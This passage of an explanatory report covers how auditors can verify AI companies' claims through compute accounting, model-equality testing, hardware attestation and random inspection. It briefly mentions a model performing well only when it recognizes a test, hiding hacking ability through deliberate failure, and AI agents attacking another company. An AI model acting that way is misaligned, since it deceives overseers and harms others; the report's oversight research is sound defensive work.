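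The inspectors also wiped the insides of the glove boxes, the sealed cabinets where technicians handled fresh plutonium, and sent the samples to laboratories in Europe and the United States. *North Korean Plutonium Production* (Albright, 1994) describes three results that contradicted the declaration.

One result concerned the age of the plutonium. One form of it, plutonium-241, slowly turns into americium-241, with half of it decaying in about 14.3 years. Separation removes the americium, which then starts to build up again from zero. After t years, the ratio between them is roughly:

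americium-241 ÷ remaining plutonium-241 = 2^(t ÷ 14.3) − 1

The ratio of americium-241 to plutonium-241 is about 5 percent one year after separation, 10 percent after two and 16 percent after three. If North Korea had separated plutonium only in 1990, the plutonium sampled in 1992 should all have been about two years old. Instead, the samples suggested separate operations in 1989, 1990 and 1991.

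The inspectors also compared the share of plutonium-240 in different samples. This share rises the longer fuel stays in a reactor, so it helps to identify a batch of fuel. Plutonium and waste from the same rods should have had the same share, but the share in the waste and the glove boxes differed from that in the declared plutonium. This implied that North Korea had processed other fuel. Finally, the IAEA calculated that the fuel had received more radiation in the reactor than North Korea claimed, and so had produced more plutonium.

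North Korea replied that waste from a 1975 experiment had mixed with the newer waste, and that the IAEA had misjudged how radiation varied across the reactor. Some American and IAEA officials accepted that this might explain a few of the differences, but it could not explain the glove box measurements.

The method worked because every operation used the same equipment and left residue there. North Korea controlled the building but had not removed the residue, and it did not control the laboratories. But the samples could not show how much plutonium was missing from the declaration. The IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) states that the undeclared amount could be "grams or kilograms".

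The IAEA wanted samples from two suspected nuclear waste sites in North Korea. American satellite photographs taken over several years showed that workers had covered one site with earth and buried the lower floor of a building at the other. Inspectors had visited the building in September 1992 without finding the buried floor. North Korea refused further access, saying that the sites were military and that the IAEA was relying on information from a third party. In April 1993, the IAEA's board found North Korea in breach of its safeguards agreement.

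In spring 1994, North Korea destroyed another source of evidence by unloading the reactor so fast that inspectors could not select fuel rods from known positions. Measurements of those rods could have shown whether the fuel had been in the reactor since 1986, as North Korea claimed. Auditors therefore need to secure physical evidence before arguing about what it means.

### Adding up an AI company's computing

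Unlike the glove boxes, the logs from an AI company's training run do not contain traces of its other runs. But all of the company's runs use the same limited supply of chips, so a hidden run takes up some of that supply. In compute accounting, the auditor compares the computation the chips could have done with the computation the company declares.

Suppose a company has 20,000 chips. Each can perform at most 10^15 operations, or basic steps of arithmetic, per second. In practice, chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so the auditor assumes 40 percent utilisation, meaning that they average 40 percent of their top speed. Over 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds, they perform:

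20,000 × 10^15 × 0.40 × 7,776,000 ≈ 6.2 × 10^25 operations

The company declares 5.0 × 10^25 operations, which leaves 1.2 × 10^25, about a fifth of the total, unexplained. The gap could be a hidden training run. But if the chips averaged only 32 percent utilisation, they would have performed about 5.0 × 10^25 operations, which matches the declared figure.

Repeated work could also explain the gap. Chips often recalculate intermediate results because storing them would take too much memory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a company that declares 10^25 operations for a run in which its chips performed 1.5 × 10^25. In the 20,000-chip example, about 24 percent extra work would account for the difference.

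The auditor should not simply accept the company's utilisation figure, because a company that wanted to hide a run could claim 32 percent. Baker and colleagues note that utilisation can range from below 1 percent to around 90 percent, depending on the hardware, the type of work and how well engineers have organized it. They propose three ways to reduce the uncertainty:

- The auditor can assume that the company used its chips efficiently. If similar runs elsewhere reach 40 percent, the declared work needs about 34.7 million chip-hours (one chip running for one hour). The chips were available for 43.2 million, so the company has to explain the other 8.5 million.
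- The auditor can estimate the operations from the chips' power use, and limit how much repeated work the company may claim.
- The auditor can check whether each chip's pattern of power use or data traffic fits the work the company declared for it.

The first approach puts the burden of proof on the company, but it can wrongly flag an honest company whose engineers are inefficient or whose chips keep failing. The auditor could rerun a short part of the declared training on similar chips and time it. If the sample reached 40 percent, the company would have to show records of the failures or idle time that slowed the full run.

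### The smallest run an auditor can find

The auditor can detect a hidden run only if it is large compared with the error in the estimate. In the example, each percentage point of utilisation represents about 1.6 × 10^24 operations. If the auditor knows utilisation to within 4 points, the estimated total could be wrong by 6.2 × 10^24 operations in either direction. To avoid accusing an honest company, the auditor raises an alarm only when the gap between the estimated and reported totals is larger than that.

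A hidden run can escape if the auditor has also underestimated the total by the same amount. A run is therefore certain to trigger the alarm only if it is more than twice the possible error:

smallest run certain to be found = 2 × possible error

| Possible error in utilisation | Gap that triggers an alarm | Smallest run certain to be found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 1.6 × 10^24 | 3.1 × 10^24 |
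| 4 percentage points | 6.2 × 10^24 | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| 8 percentage points | 1.2 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^25 |

The gap in the example would trigger an alarm if the error were 4 points, but not if it were 8. Even at 4 points, the auditor could miss a run of 10^25 operations, the level above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. Reducing the error to 1 point would be hard. Baker and colleagues cite Meta's finding that the training speed of Llama 3 varied by 1 to 2 percent with the time of day. At 40 percent utilisation, that variation alone shifts utilisation by 0.4 to 0.8 points.

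A larger company could hide a larger run. If the company had 200,000 chips and the auditor's error stayed at 4 points, the smallest run certain to be found would be 1.2 × 10^26 operations. Random errors would partly cancel out across many chips, but a wrong assumption about the efficiency of all the chips would not.

### Which outside records could auditors use?

No auditor appears to have published a full compute account of an AI company. Several outside organizations hold records that could contribute to one.

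| Record | Who can provide it | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sales | Chip makers and distributors | How many chips the company bought | Misses rented chips and those bought second-hand |
| Cloud bills | Firms that rent out chips | How many chip-hours the company paid for | Does not show what the chips did |
| Electricity | Power companies, or the auditor's own meters | How busy a data centre was | Hard to convert into operations |
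| Network traffic | Internet providers, or devices the auditor installs | Whether chips were exchanging data or serving customers | Internet providers see only data that leaves the site |

Chip sales records matter most for checking whether the company has declared all its chips. If the company in the example had another 5,000 chips at an undeclared site, those chips could perform about 1.6 × 10^25 operations in 90 days, and even a perfect account of the declared 20,000 chips would include none of those operations.

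*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed tracking specialized AI chips through the supply chain so that nobody could secretly collect a large number. The chips would also save occasional snapshots of the model they were training, which inspectors could compare with the company's records. But manufacturers had already sold hundreds of thousands of chips, many without the necessary security features and some in places that governments might not be able to find. Shavit recognized that his system could not detect training runs small enough to use only these chips. Baker and colleagues suggest checking the location and owner of a random sample of chips from manufacture to destruction, which would also catch some resales.

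Cloud bills are the easiest record to use because the industry already charges by the chip-hour. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, the unexplained 8.5 million chip-hours would cost $17 million, and the payment should appear in the accounts of both the company and its cloud provider. The auditor should get the bills directly from the provider and ask other large providers whether the company is a customer. A company that owns its data centres has no such bills, so an auditor would need electricity records or meters.

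At about 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and other equipment, 20,000 busy chips use 28 megawatts, roughly as much as 20,000 American homes. A power company would notice if a supposedly idle site used that much. It would have much more trouble noticing if an AI company trained a new model on chips it claimed were answering customers' questions, since both tasks use a lot of power.

Researchers are trying to distinguish AI training from customer work by how power use changes over time. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) considers an operator that secretly replaces customer work with training, while the auditor sees only the site's total power use. Training repeats the same steps, so in the paper's model its power use rises and falls at a regular frequency. Customer work lacks this pattern. But the meter smooths the signal and adds noise, which can make the pattern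 harder to detect.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) examines the current flowing to the chips themselves. It cites recordings from Nvidia chips, including recordings of training hidden within declared customer work. Researchers can use these to test a detector on known deceptions, but an auditor using the detector would need sensors inside the data centre and a way to tell whether anyone had tampered with them. Baker and colleagues suggest putting meters on the unit that supplies power to each server and protecting the meters with cameras and tamper-evident packaging.

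Network records could help distinguish training from customer work, because training a large model requires chips to exchange a great deal of data. Most of this traffic stays inside the data centre, where an internet provider cannot see it, so the auditor would have to install devices that record a random sample. Baker and colleagues want both sides to inspect these devices so that neither can use them for spying or sabotage. The company's own network logs would be easier to get, but they would not be independent evidence because the company controls them.

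### Risks that leave almost no compute trace

Compute accounting is best at finding large training runs, but a dangerous test result can come from very little computing. Suppose a company gives a model 1,000 hacking tasks, the model writes 100,000 tokens (pieces of words) on each, and each token takes 2 × 10^11 operations. The test takes 2 × 10^19 operations, which the 20,000 chips in the example could perform in about 2.5 seconds at 40 percent utilisation. An electricity meter could not help an auditor find a suppressed result from that test.

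Even if the auditor could prove that the test took place, computing records would not show who saw the score or why they left it out of the safety report. Nor would they reveal a decision to ignore a warning or raise a danger threshold. A stolen model is also hard to trace because, as Shavit points out, anyone who obtains a trained model's weights can copy them undetectably and run the model on consumer hardware. Minor retraining of an existing model may need too little computing to stand out.

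Auditors can sometimes use other outside records instead. If a contractor ran the hacking test, the auditor can ask the contractor for the original score. If a model attacked another company, as OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the victim has its own logs. Without such a record, the auditor will probably need a source inside the company.

### What if the supplier depends on the developer?

Suppliers are not always independent of AI developers. Google designs its own AI chips and runs them in its own data centres, so its chip records and cloud records would both come from Google. Microsoft, Amazon and Google have each invested in AI developers that rent their data centres. A smaller data centre firm might earn most of its revenue from one developer and fear losing the contract. Baker and colleagues warn that a chip maker could also collude with a developer, especially if both are from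 the same country.

Outside records can be seriously misleading if the party supplying them isn't independent of the company. Wirecard's auditors accepted letters from a trustee whose independence apparently nobody had checked. Before relying on a supplier's record, an AI auditor should find out who owns the supplier, how much of its revenue comes from the developer, and who recommended it. If a developer owns the supplier, the auditor should treat the supplier's records as the developer's own.

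A commercial relationship is less damaging than ownership. A power company that earns 2 percent of its revenue from a developer has little reason to risk its licence by falsifying a meter reading. A cloud provider that earns 60 percent of its revenue from that developer has a much stronger motive to issue a false bill. But it would also have to make the bill agree with its own accounts, tax returns and electricity use, which would require more people to take part.

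An auditor who distrusts a supplier can check records from further up the supply chain. The factory that made the chips has its own production records, and a grid operator may have measured the power reaching the site. An auditor can also check some claims without asking a supplier. For example, Baker and colleagues suggest estimating a chip's top speed by comparing the chip with known ones or scanning its internal layers.

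Regulators could give suppliers a reason to cooperate. Baker and colleagues propose reporting duties for cloud providers, which are better placed than an international inspector to notice a violation on their own chips. If an inspector later found an unreported violation, that could indicate that the provider was complicit. A voluntary auditor can't impose such duties, but the developer can sign a letter at the start that authorizes its suppliers to answer the auditor directly, as companies already do with their banks in financial audits.

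## Testing whether the audited model is the one in use

Supplier records can show how much computing power a company bought, but not which model answered the auditor's questions. The company usually connects the auditor to a model and says which one it is. In model substitution, the auditor tests one model while customers or staff use another. In a configuration change, everyone uses the same model, but the company has changed its setup, such as its instructions, its safety filters or how randomly it picks words. In both cases, the auditor's results may not apply to the system people use.

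Companies often substitute one model for another for honest reasons, such as fixing a fault or serving more customers. Substitution becomes coordinated misreporting when people at the company plan it to mislead the auditor. The plan may involve only the few engineers who manage the auditor's account, so interviews with other staff are unlikely to uncover it.

### How road tests exposed Volkswagen

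Volkswagen's diesel cars passed American emissions tests for years. In the official test, the car runs on rollers in a laboratory, following a fixed pattern of speeds. In November 2012, the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organization, invited proposals to measure what such cars emitted on the road. It wanted to find out for European governments whether diesel cars could be clean in real conditions.

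A team at West Virginia University tested a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW between March and May 2013. The team drove five routes: a Los Angeles highway, the hills outside the city, and the centres of Los Angeles, San Diego and San Francisco (CAFEE, 2016). On the road, one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times as much nitrogen oxide as the federal standard allowed, and the other 5 to 20 times as much, according to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015). Both Volkswagens met the standard on rollers at the California Air Resources Board (CARB) laboratory. The BMW mostly met it on the road too, so road driving alone could not explain the Volkswagens' higher emissions there.

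The team submitted its final report on 15 May 2014, and Volkswagen engineers admitted the cause to CARB on 3 September 2015, according to a timeline from CAFEE (2019). In between, Volkswagen blamed technical faults and unusual driving conditions. It recalled the cars for repair, but CARB tested repaired cars and found little improvement. Volkswagen confessed only after regulators made clear that they would not approve its 2016 diesel models without a proper explanation. Its software recognized the official test and ran the emission controls fully only during that test. In 2017, the company pleaded guilty to conspiracy and obstruction of justice.

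The road measurements revealed a problem but did not identify the cause. Regulators needed almost 16 months, repeated tests and the power to block sales to find it. An auditor in a voluntary AI audit cannot block sales, and a developer may replace a model several times in 16 months.

### Tests that look like ordinary use

The university's researchers could drive the same cars as customers, so they did not depend on Volkswagen for their evidence. An AI auditor can similarly buy ordinary accounts and compare the answers they receive with those from the audit. The company should not be able to identify the accounts by name, payment method or location.

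A company can also recognize auditors by the questions they ask. Meta runs a public library of advertisements that regulators can search for fraud. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* cites a 2025 Reuters report that Meta tracked the keywords and celebrity names Japanese regulators searched for, then ran the same searches and deleted the scam advertisements that appeared. The regulators saw fewer scam advertisements, but Meta had not introduced systematic checks on its advertisers.

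Standard safety tests are easy to recognize because their questions are public or have an unusual format. An auditor can write new questions that resemble customers' real requests, spread them over several weeks and mix them with harmless ones.

Auditors cannot use ordinary accounts to test models that only employees use. Instead, an auditor could sit with a randomly chosen employee and enter questions through the tool the employee uses every day. The company would know that an auditor was present, but it would have less chance to prepare a special version of the model.

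### Comparing two sets of answers

A model can answer the same prompt differently each time because its word choice is partly random. A single mismatch between answers from the audited model and the public one therefore doesn't prove that the models differ. The auditor needs many answers from each, and a statistical test to decide whether the differences are larger than chance would produce.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed such a test for endpoints, the online addresses to which customers' software sends prompts. It works as follows:

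1. The auditor starts from a null hypothesis, an assumption to test. Here it is that both endpoints give the same answers with the same frequencies.
2. The auditor collects samples. In the main simulations, these were about ten answers from each endpoint to each of 25 prompts.
3. The auditor calculates a test statistic, a single number for how far apart the two sets are.
4. The auditor works out how often chance alone would produce a number that large. If the answer is below a limit set in advance, often 5 percent, the auditor rejects the null hypothesis.

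To calculate the statistic, Gao and colleagues line up two answers to the same prompt and count the positions where both have the same token. They average this count for pairs within each set and for pairs across the sets:

distance = average match within set A + average match within set B − 2 × average match between A and B

Suppose, with invented figures, that two answers from the audited model match at 12 positions on average, two from the public endpoint match at 14, and a pair with one from each matches at 9. The distance is 12 + 14 − (2 × 9) = 8. To see whether 8 is large, the auditor shuffles all the answers into two random piles and recalculates the distance, 1,000 times. If only four shuffles give 8 or more, chance would rarely produce such a gap, so the audited model and the public endpoint probably differ.

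A test's power is the probability that it detects a real difference. Gao and colleagues' test had a median power of 77.4 percent against models that they had compressed or whose output they had watermarked, but it was much weaker at detecting a slight reduction in numerical precision. It was better at detecting that one model had been replaced with another. Even when it compared individual characters, which is harder, it caught every swap between unrelated models and about three-quarters of swaps between closely related ones.

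Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints that offered Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. They compared each with the weights Meta had published, for less than $1 per audit, and flagged 11 as different. Perplexity's version of one Llama model differed from Meta's about as much as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo did. The test could not show whether Perplexity had used another model, compressed this one or changed its settings.

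One of the researchers, Percy Liang, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints passed every test. The paper discloses his connection to the company, and the researchers published their code and data so others could repeat the work.

An auditor of a closed model has no published weights to compare it against. The auditor can instead compare the public model's answers with those saved during the audit, but a match shows only that the public model behaves like the one the auditor saw. If the company recognized tests and sent them to the same doctored version both during the audit and afterward, the answers would still match.

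### When only some answers come from another model

A company might use the audited model for most requests and a different one for the rest. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) points out that a provider can cut its costs by secretly substituting a cheaper model, and that customers who see only prompts and answers have difficulty detecting the switch.

A partial substitution is even harder to detect because the distance depends on the square of the share of answers that come from another model. If that share is 20 percent, the distance is only 0.2² = 4 percent of its value for a complete swap, which is easily lost in random variation. An auditor would need roughly 25 times as many answers to detect it as clearly. That is affordable when a basic audit costs under $1, but the company is also more likely to notice thousands of similar prompts.

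*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test that avoids recognizable patterns of questions, because a provider could redirect suspected tests to the real model. The auditor must run a genuine copy of the model locally, and the developer of a closed model would have to supply that copy under strict controls.

*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) examines services that pass customers' prompts on to other companies' models. Its test uses five prompts and 250 requests per audit. Across 240 pairs of models, the test detected complete swaps of one model for another at high rates. In simulations, it could also estimate which other model a service was using and for what share of answers.

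In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) identified 17 unofficial services that resold access to well-known models without documenting where the answers came from. Researchers had used these services in 187 academic papers. The team tested 24 endpoints from three of the services, and 11 failed a check of whether their answers fitted the advertised model. On a medical exam, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84 percent through Google and about 37 percent through the resellers.

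Zhang and colleagues do not infer intent from a failed check, and they warn that an endpoint that passes may use another model the following week. The results are weak evidence of how often AI developers mislead their auditors, because resellers can save money by substituting a cheaper model and have much less reputation to lose than developers do.

### When an honest change fails the test

An equality test could reject the null hypothesis even if the weights are the same, because a developer might change the instructions that come before every prompt or make the model choose words more cautiously. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* reports such rejections after settings were changed. *CertClaim* (2026) criticizes existing tests for comparing a service with the claimed model in only one configuration, which makes an honest provider's update look like a swap.

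One solution is to widen the null hypothesis to cover a range of legitimate ways to run the same model. *API-TAIL* (2026) does this because providers rarely document their settings. Gao and colleagues had used a simple version, flagging an endpoint only if it differed from Meta's model at both full and half precision. This kept false alarms rare but made real swaps harder to detect, and a longer list of acceptable configurations would make them harder still.

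An auditor with the company's cooperation can do better than an outsider by asking for a signed list of every configuration in use, with dates. If the public endpoint matches none of them, the company has to explain why. If it matches a listed configuration that the auditor never tested, the company has been honest. The auditor still has to check that this configuration's safeguards are no weaker than those of the tested ones, because removing a safety filter can matter more than replacing one model with a similar one.

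### What can an auditor guarantee if the company knows the questions?

Sometimes the auditor cannot keep the audit secret, because the law requires advance notice or the company has to run the test. Fairness researchers have studied how much a company could conceal in these cases. They usually consider a model that makes yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to grant a loan, and measure the difference in approval rates between two groups.

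*Active Fairness Auditing* (Yan and Zhang, 2022) considers a company that answers honestly during the audit and changes its model afterwards. The new model must still give the same answers to the audited questions, in case the auditor asks them again. An audit is manipulation-proof if its estimate stays accurate to within a set margin for every model the company could switch to under this rule.

Asking random questions does not ensure that the audited model is the one in use. If an auditor checks a random 100 of a group's 200 loan applicants, the estimate of the group's approval rate will probably be accurate that day. But a sufficiently flexible replacement model could give the same answers for those 100 applicants and different answers for the other 100, which would change the group's approval rate by up to 50 percentage points.

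The auditor does much better with a simple model. If a bank approves everyone above a certain credit score, and there are 1,000 possible cutoffs, the auditor can halve the possibilities with each question by asking about an applicant in the middle of the remaining range. This identifies the cutoff in about ten questions. Any cutoff model that gives the same answers must treat every other applicant the same way.

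Large language models are far too flexible for this guarantee, because a developer can retrain one to answer new questions differently while answering the old ones as before. Auditors also tend not to use earlier answers to choose later questions. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024) notes that this was true of most published audits of web platforms that relied only on questions and answers.

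*Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot et al., 2025) considers a more hostile company, which recognizes every audit question and gives the auditor different answers from those its users get. The auditor's only defence is to know something about what honest answers should look like. The auditor has to keep this knowledge secret, because a company that had it could choose answers that look both fair and honest.

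Suppose the auditor has private records of which of 1,000 past applicants, in two groups of 500, repaid their loans. The bank's model approves 60 percent of one group and 50 percent of the other. To hide the gap, the bank falsely reports that the model would approve 50 more people in the second group. If none of those 50 repaid, the false report might raise the model's error rate from 15 to 20 percent. The auditor will catch the bank if it knows that honest models never exceed 18 percent on this task, but the bank will pass if honest models sometimes reach 22 percent.

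Experiments with American census data and photographs of celebrities gave similar results. Companies could hide differences of 10 to 20 percentage points between groups. Asking more questions, up to 5,000, reduced the amount they could hide to zero in only one of four settings. That setting was recognizing whether someone was smiling, an easy task on which honest models all performed about equally well.

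### Hiding the questions among others

A company that knows exactly which answers count may need to change very few of them. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* calculates that in an audit of 400 people split equally between two groups, changing two answers can hide a difference of one percentage point.

The paper proposes making the company answer a much larger set of questions before it knows which ones matter. The company first commits to all its answers so that it cannot change them later. The auditor then uses a cryptographic method to retrieve some of them without revealing which. To be confident of passing, a dishonest company would have to falsify many more answers.

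Each false answer might also hit a "canary", a question whose true answer the auditor already knows, for instance from an ordinary customer account. If the company changes m of n answers and cannot recognize the k canaries, the chance of catching it is:

P(caught) = 1 − (1 − m/n)^k

With 20 canaries, the auditor has about a 10 percent chance of catching 2 changes in 400 answers. To hide a difference of ten percentage points, a company would have to change 20 answers, which would raise the chance to about 64 percent.

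These methods work less well for dangerous capabilities. The bank had to give some visibly wrong answers to hide unfair treatment, but a company can hide a model's hacking ability just by making the model fail, and a deliberate failure looks the same as a real one. The auditor could compare the score with those of similar models, but a surprisingly weak result would justify further questions rather than an accusation. Canaries are more useful here. If the public model solves a task that the audited version failed repeatedly, the auditor has good reason to ask the company for an explanation.

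### An attested audit, step by step

Instead of inferring which model answered, an auditor can use hardware that records it. Many modern processors can create an enclave, a sealed area whose contents even the computer's owner cannot read or alter. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed and built an audit that runs inside one:

1. The auditor and a regulator agree on the test questions and the software that will score them.
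2. The enclave starts from published software. The hardware signs a report of what is running, which the company and the auditor each check.
3. The company sends its model in encrypted form, and the auditor sends the test. Only the enclave can decrypt them, so the auditor never sees the weights and the company never sees the questions.
4. The enclave calculates a hash of the model and another of the test, so that any later change to either file would show.
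5. The enclave runs the test. The hardware signs an attestation that links the two hashes to the score, and the enclave publishes it in a public log.
6. When customers use the model later, it runs in another enclave, which refuses to start unless the model's hash matches the one in the log. Each answer comes with a signed record of the model that produced it.

An attested test alone does not rule out substitution, because the first five steps prove only which model was tested. The sixth step is the only one that proves customers are using that model.

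Schnabl and colleagues tried the design on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model. They had to compress it to fit in an enclave on an ordinary processor, and ran a less compressed version on the graphics chip.

| | Processor with enclave | Processor without enclave | Graphics chip without enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
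| Score on a general knowledge test | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

The enclave setup cost about 48 times as much as the graphics chip. One such machine would take about 21 months to produce the 100 million tokens in the hacking test described earlier. Most of the extra cost came from using an ordinary processor, but some newer graphics chips, such as Nvidia's H100, can create enclaves themselves. Schnabl and colleagues expect that a finished version using these chips could reduce the overhead to about five times.

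Frontier models are much larger and run on many chips at once. Schnabl and colleagues said the enclaves available in 2025 did not support running a model this way. AVERI's 2026 trial with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite suggests that attestation has since become practical for at least some commercial models.

An attestation is only as trustworthy as the hardware maker that signs it. Researchers have repeatedly found flaws in such hardware, and a developer that makes its own chips, as Google does, partly vouches for itself. The audit could run on hardware from several manufacturers, so a developer trying to cheat would have to defeat all of them. But the developer's weights would then be exposed if any one enclave failed.

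The hash also has to cover more than the weights, because otherwise the company can remove a safety filter without changing the hash. But if it includes the filters, instructions and connected tools, every small update produces a new hash, and someone has to decide whether the model needs another audit.

Attestation would not have caught Volkswagen's emissions cheating. The cars in the laboratory ran the same software as the cars on the road, so secure hardware would have signed the passing result. A model that behaves well only when it recognizes a test could also receive a valid attestation, so auditors still need tests that look like ordinary use.

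### Proving a result without revealing the model

A zero-knowledge proof lets an auditor check, without seeing a model or trusting a hardware maker, that the model produced a given answer. The company first publishes a commitment, a code that fixes the model's weights without revealing them. When the auditor sends a question, the company runs the model and returns the answer with a proof that those weights produced it. The auditor's software checks the proof against the commitment. If the cryptography is sound, it is practically impossible to forge a proof that the committed model produced another model's answer.

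To build the proof, the company has to encode the model's calculations in a form that software can verify, which takes far more work than the calculations themselves. Schnabl and colleagues describe such proofs as orders of magnitude slower than enclaves. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) reported proving one inference by a 13-billion-parameter model in under 15 minutes, with a proof smaller than 200 kilobytes. At 15 minutes each, 1,000 proofs would take more than ten days on one machine. Proving long answers would take much longer, because the model calculates each token separately.

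A company could instead provide proofs for only a sample of its answers. In *IMMACULATE*, Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026) apply verifiable computation, a family of methods for checking that a calculation was done correctly, to a small fraction of requests. They report that this reduced the service's capacity by less than 1 percent and reliably separated honest from dishonest providers in their experiments.

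If an undeclared model supplies 5 percent of answers, a random sample of 100 answers will almost certainly include at least one of them. But if the company uses that model for only one request in 10,000, perhaps for a single important customer, the chance of catching one is about 1 percent. Whoever selects the answers must also draw from all of them, because the company would never have to prove which model handled a request it left off the list.

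### What about models outside the test?

Attestations and zero-knowledge proofs can show that a particular model earned a particular score and that the same model answered a particular customer, but they don't show that the company has no other model. Without falsifying any signed record, a developer could give every customer the audited model, with a valid attestation for each answer, while its own researchers used a more capable version on ordinary chips.

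Statistical tests have the same gap, because an auditor can compare only the endpoints they can reach. The auditor needs compute accounting or an insider source to look for undeclared systems.

A company can narrow the gap by requiring attestation for internal use too. If every internal tool connected only to models whose hashes were in the log, staff could not use an undeclared model through those tools. An engineer with control of the chips could still run one, but only outside the company's normal systems, which colleagues might notice.

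## Random and unannounced inspection

An engineer who runs an undeclared model can shut it down for a week if he knows when the auditor is coming. Auditors can make such preparation harder by choosing what to examine at random (random inspection) or by not telling the company the date in advance (unannounced inspection). They can use either method alone, for instance by drawing logs at random during an announced visit.

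Random inspection and unannounced inspection both stop a company from preparing only what the auditor will examine. Staff who know that the auditor will read the logs of three training runs need to alter only those three. If the auditor might read any of 200 logs, they have to alter every one that contradicts their account or risk exposure.

Short notice also leaves staff less time to agree on an account. A manager with two weeks can brief 20 people and reconcile their accounts. With an hour's notice, she may reach fewer than half of them. Surprise is less useful against a story that staff agreed on months ago, though the auditor can still ask about details the story does not cover.

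### What a random sample can find

Suppose a company gives the auditor a list of 200 training runs, and staff have altered the records of 4 of them. The auditor examines 40 runs chosen at random and recognizes any altered record. The chance that all 4 altered records are among the 160 the auditor leaves out is:

(160/200) × (159/199) × (158/198) × (157/197) ≈ 0.41

The chance of including at least one is therefore about 59 percent. To raise it to 95 percent, the auditor would have to examine 105 of the 200 runs.

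Auditors can do better by sampling more heavily where cheating would bring the most benefit. Avenhaus (2004) recommends this in *Applications of Inspection Games*, based on work on arms control. Suppose the auditor examines 30 of the 50 largest runs and 10 of the other 150. If all 4 altered records belong to large runs, the chance of including at least one is about 98 percent. If all 4 belong to smaller runs, the chance is about 24 percent, so the auditor should not make the sample of smaller runs too small.

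The company has to give the auditor its list of runs and a hash of each run's log before the auditor draws the sample. Otherwise, staff could wait to learn which 40 runs the auditor wants and alter only those logs. The hashes let the auditor detect any later changes.

If staff left the 4 runs off the list instead of altering their records, the auditor would have no chance of picking one, even by examining all 200 listed runs. Sampling from the company's own list can therefore test whether the listed records are correct, but not whether the list is complete. To test completeness, the auditor needs a list built independently, for example from cloud bills or electricity records, and has to look for each of its entries in the company's log.

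### How often to inspect

Analysts have used game theory to plan arms inspections since the 1960s. In the simplest inspection game, a company decides whether to comply or cheat and an auditor decides whether to inspect, each without knowing the other's choice.

Suppose a company could gain $50 million by hiding a failed safety test. If the auditor catches the cheating before launch, the company loses that gain and another $200 million in fines and lost contracts. An inspection costs the auditor $1 million and always exposes cheating. Undetected cheating does $100 million of harm to the public, which the auditor counts as a loss. The table shows the results in millions of dollars, and all the figures are invented.

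| | Auditor inspects | Auditor does not inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Company complies | Company 0, auditor −1 | Company 0, auditor 0 |
| Company cheats | Company −200, auditor −1 | Company +50, auditor −100 |

Neither side can settle on a fixed plan. If the auditor never inspects, the company will cheat. If the auditor always inspects, the company will comply, and the auditor could then save $1 million by staying away. So the auditor has to be unpredictable and inspect with some probability p. On average, cheating then earns the company:

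50 × (1 − p) − 200 × p = 50 − 250p

Complying earns it nothing, so cheating is unprofitable if p is greater than 50 ÷ 250, or 20 percent. In general:

p > gain ÷ (gain + penalty)

This assumes that inspections always expose cheating. If they expose it only half the time, the auditor has to inspect more than 40 percent of the time. If they expose it less than a fifth of the time, even constant inspection will not deter the company. The penalty matters just as much. If the company risked only SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million, the auditor would have to inspect more than 98 percent of the time.

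Avenhaus applies a similar model to ticket checks on public transport in Munich. Inspectors there checked tickets about as often as the model recommends, but in 1997 the city treasurer complained that the fines covered only about half of what the inspectors cost. Avenhaus suggests this was partly because habitual fare dodgers recognized the inspectors before they could check tickets. An auditor's request for a visitor's badge could similarly alert an AI company to an inspection.

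An auditor who decides each time whether to inspect will be tempted to skip visits to a company that seems honest. In the example, the only equilibrium is for the auditor to inspect 20 percent of the time and the company to cheat 1 percent of the time, just often enough to make inspections worth their cost. An auditor who publicly commits to inspecting 21 percent of the time can deter cheating completely. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) calls this leadership, because the inspector announces a strategy and sticks to it. The auditor should publish the inspection rate but keep the dates secret.

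In a later model, from *Recursive inspection games* (von Stengel, 2016), such a commitment keeps the inspected party honest only while inspections remain. If a contract allows two visits a year and the auditor has made both by June, the company knows it won't be inspected again that year. The auditor can avoid this by giving every week the same 10 percent chance of a visit, regardless of earlier visits. A deception that has to last eight weeks then has a 57 percent chance of coinciding with at least one visit (1 − 0.9^8), but one that takes a single afternoon will usually escape detection.

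### Certain audits in Indonesia

In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) tested how people who handle public money respond to a higher chance of an audit. He studied 608 Indonesian villages that were about to surface a dirt road, typically with a grant of about $8,800. The villagers in charge of a project could agree with suppliers to inflate receipts, or bill for labour that neighbours had given free, and keep the extra money.

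The government's audit agency normally checked about 4 percent of these projects. Olken selected 283 of the villages for a guaranteed audit. He chose whole subdistricts at random, each typically containing 10 to 20 villages, to keep news of the audits from influencing the other villages in the study. Before construction began, his team told the selected villages that the agency would definitely audit them and read out the results at a public meeting.

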